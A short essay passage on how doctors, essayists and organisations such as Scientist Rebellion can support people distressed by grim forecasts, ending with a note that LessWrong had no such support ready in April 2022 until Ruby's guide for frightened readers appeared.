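A doctor can ask how much a patient wants to know, watch their face, and see them again next week. An essayist can't do that, but can warn readers at the start about what is coming and tell them where to find help. An organisation can do much more, as Scientist Rebellion did when it began to treat its members' depression as a problem it could solve. The activist who described this thought that climate collapse might come within ten years and that the world was doing far too little to prevent it. The group set up task forces, events and training on mental health without softening this view for its members.

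LessWrong had no such support ready in April 2022. Ruby's first guide for frightened readers appeared on 13 April, twelve days after the post.
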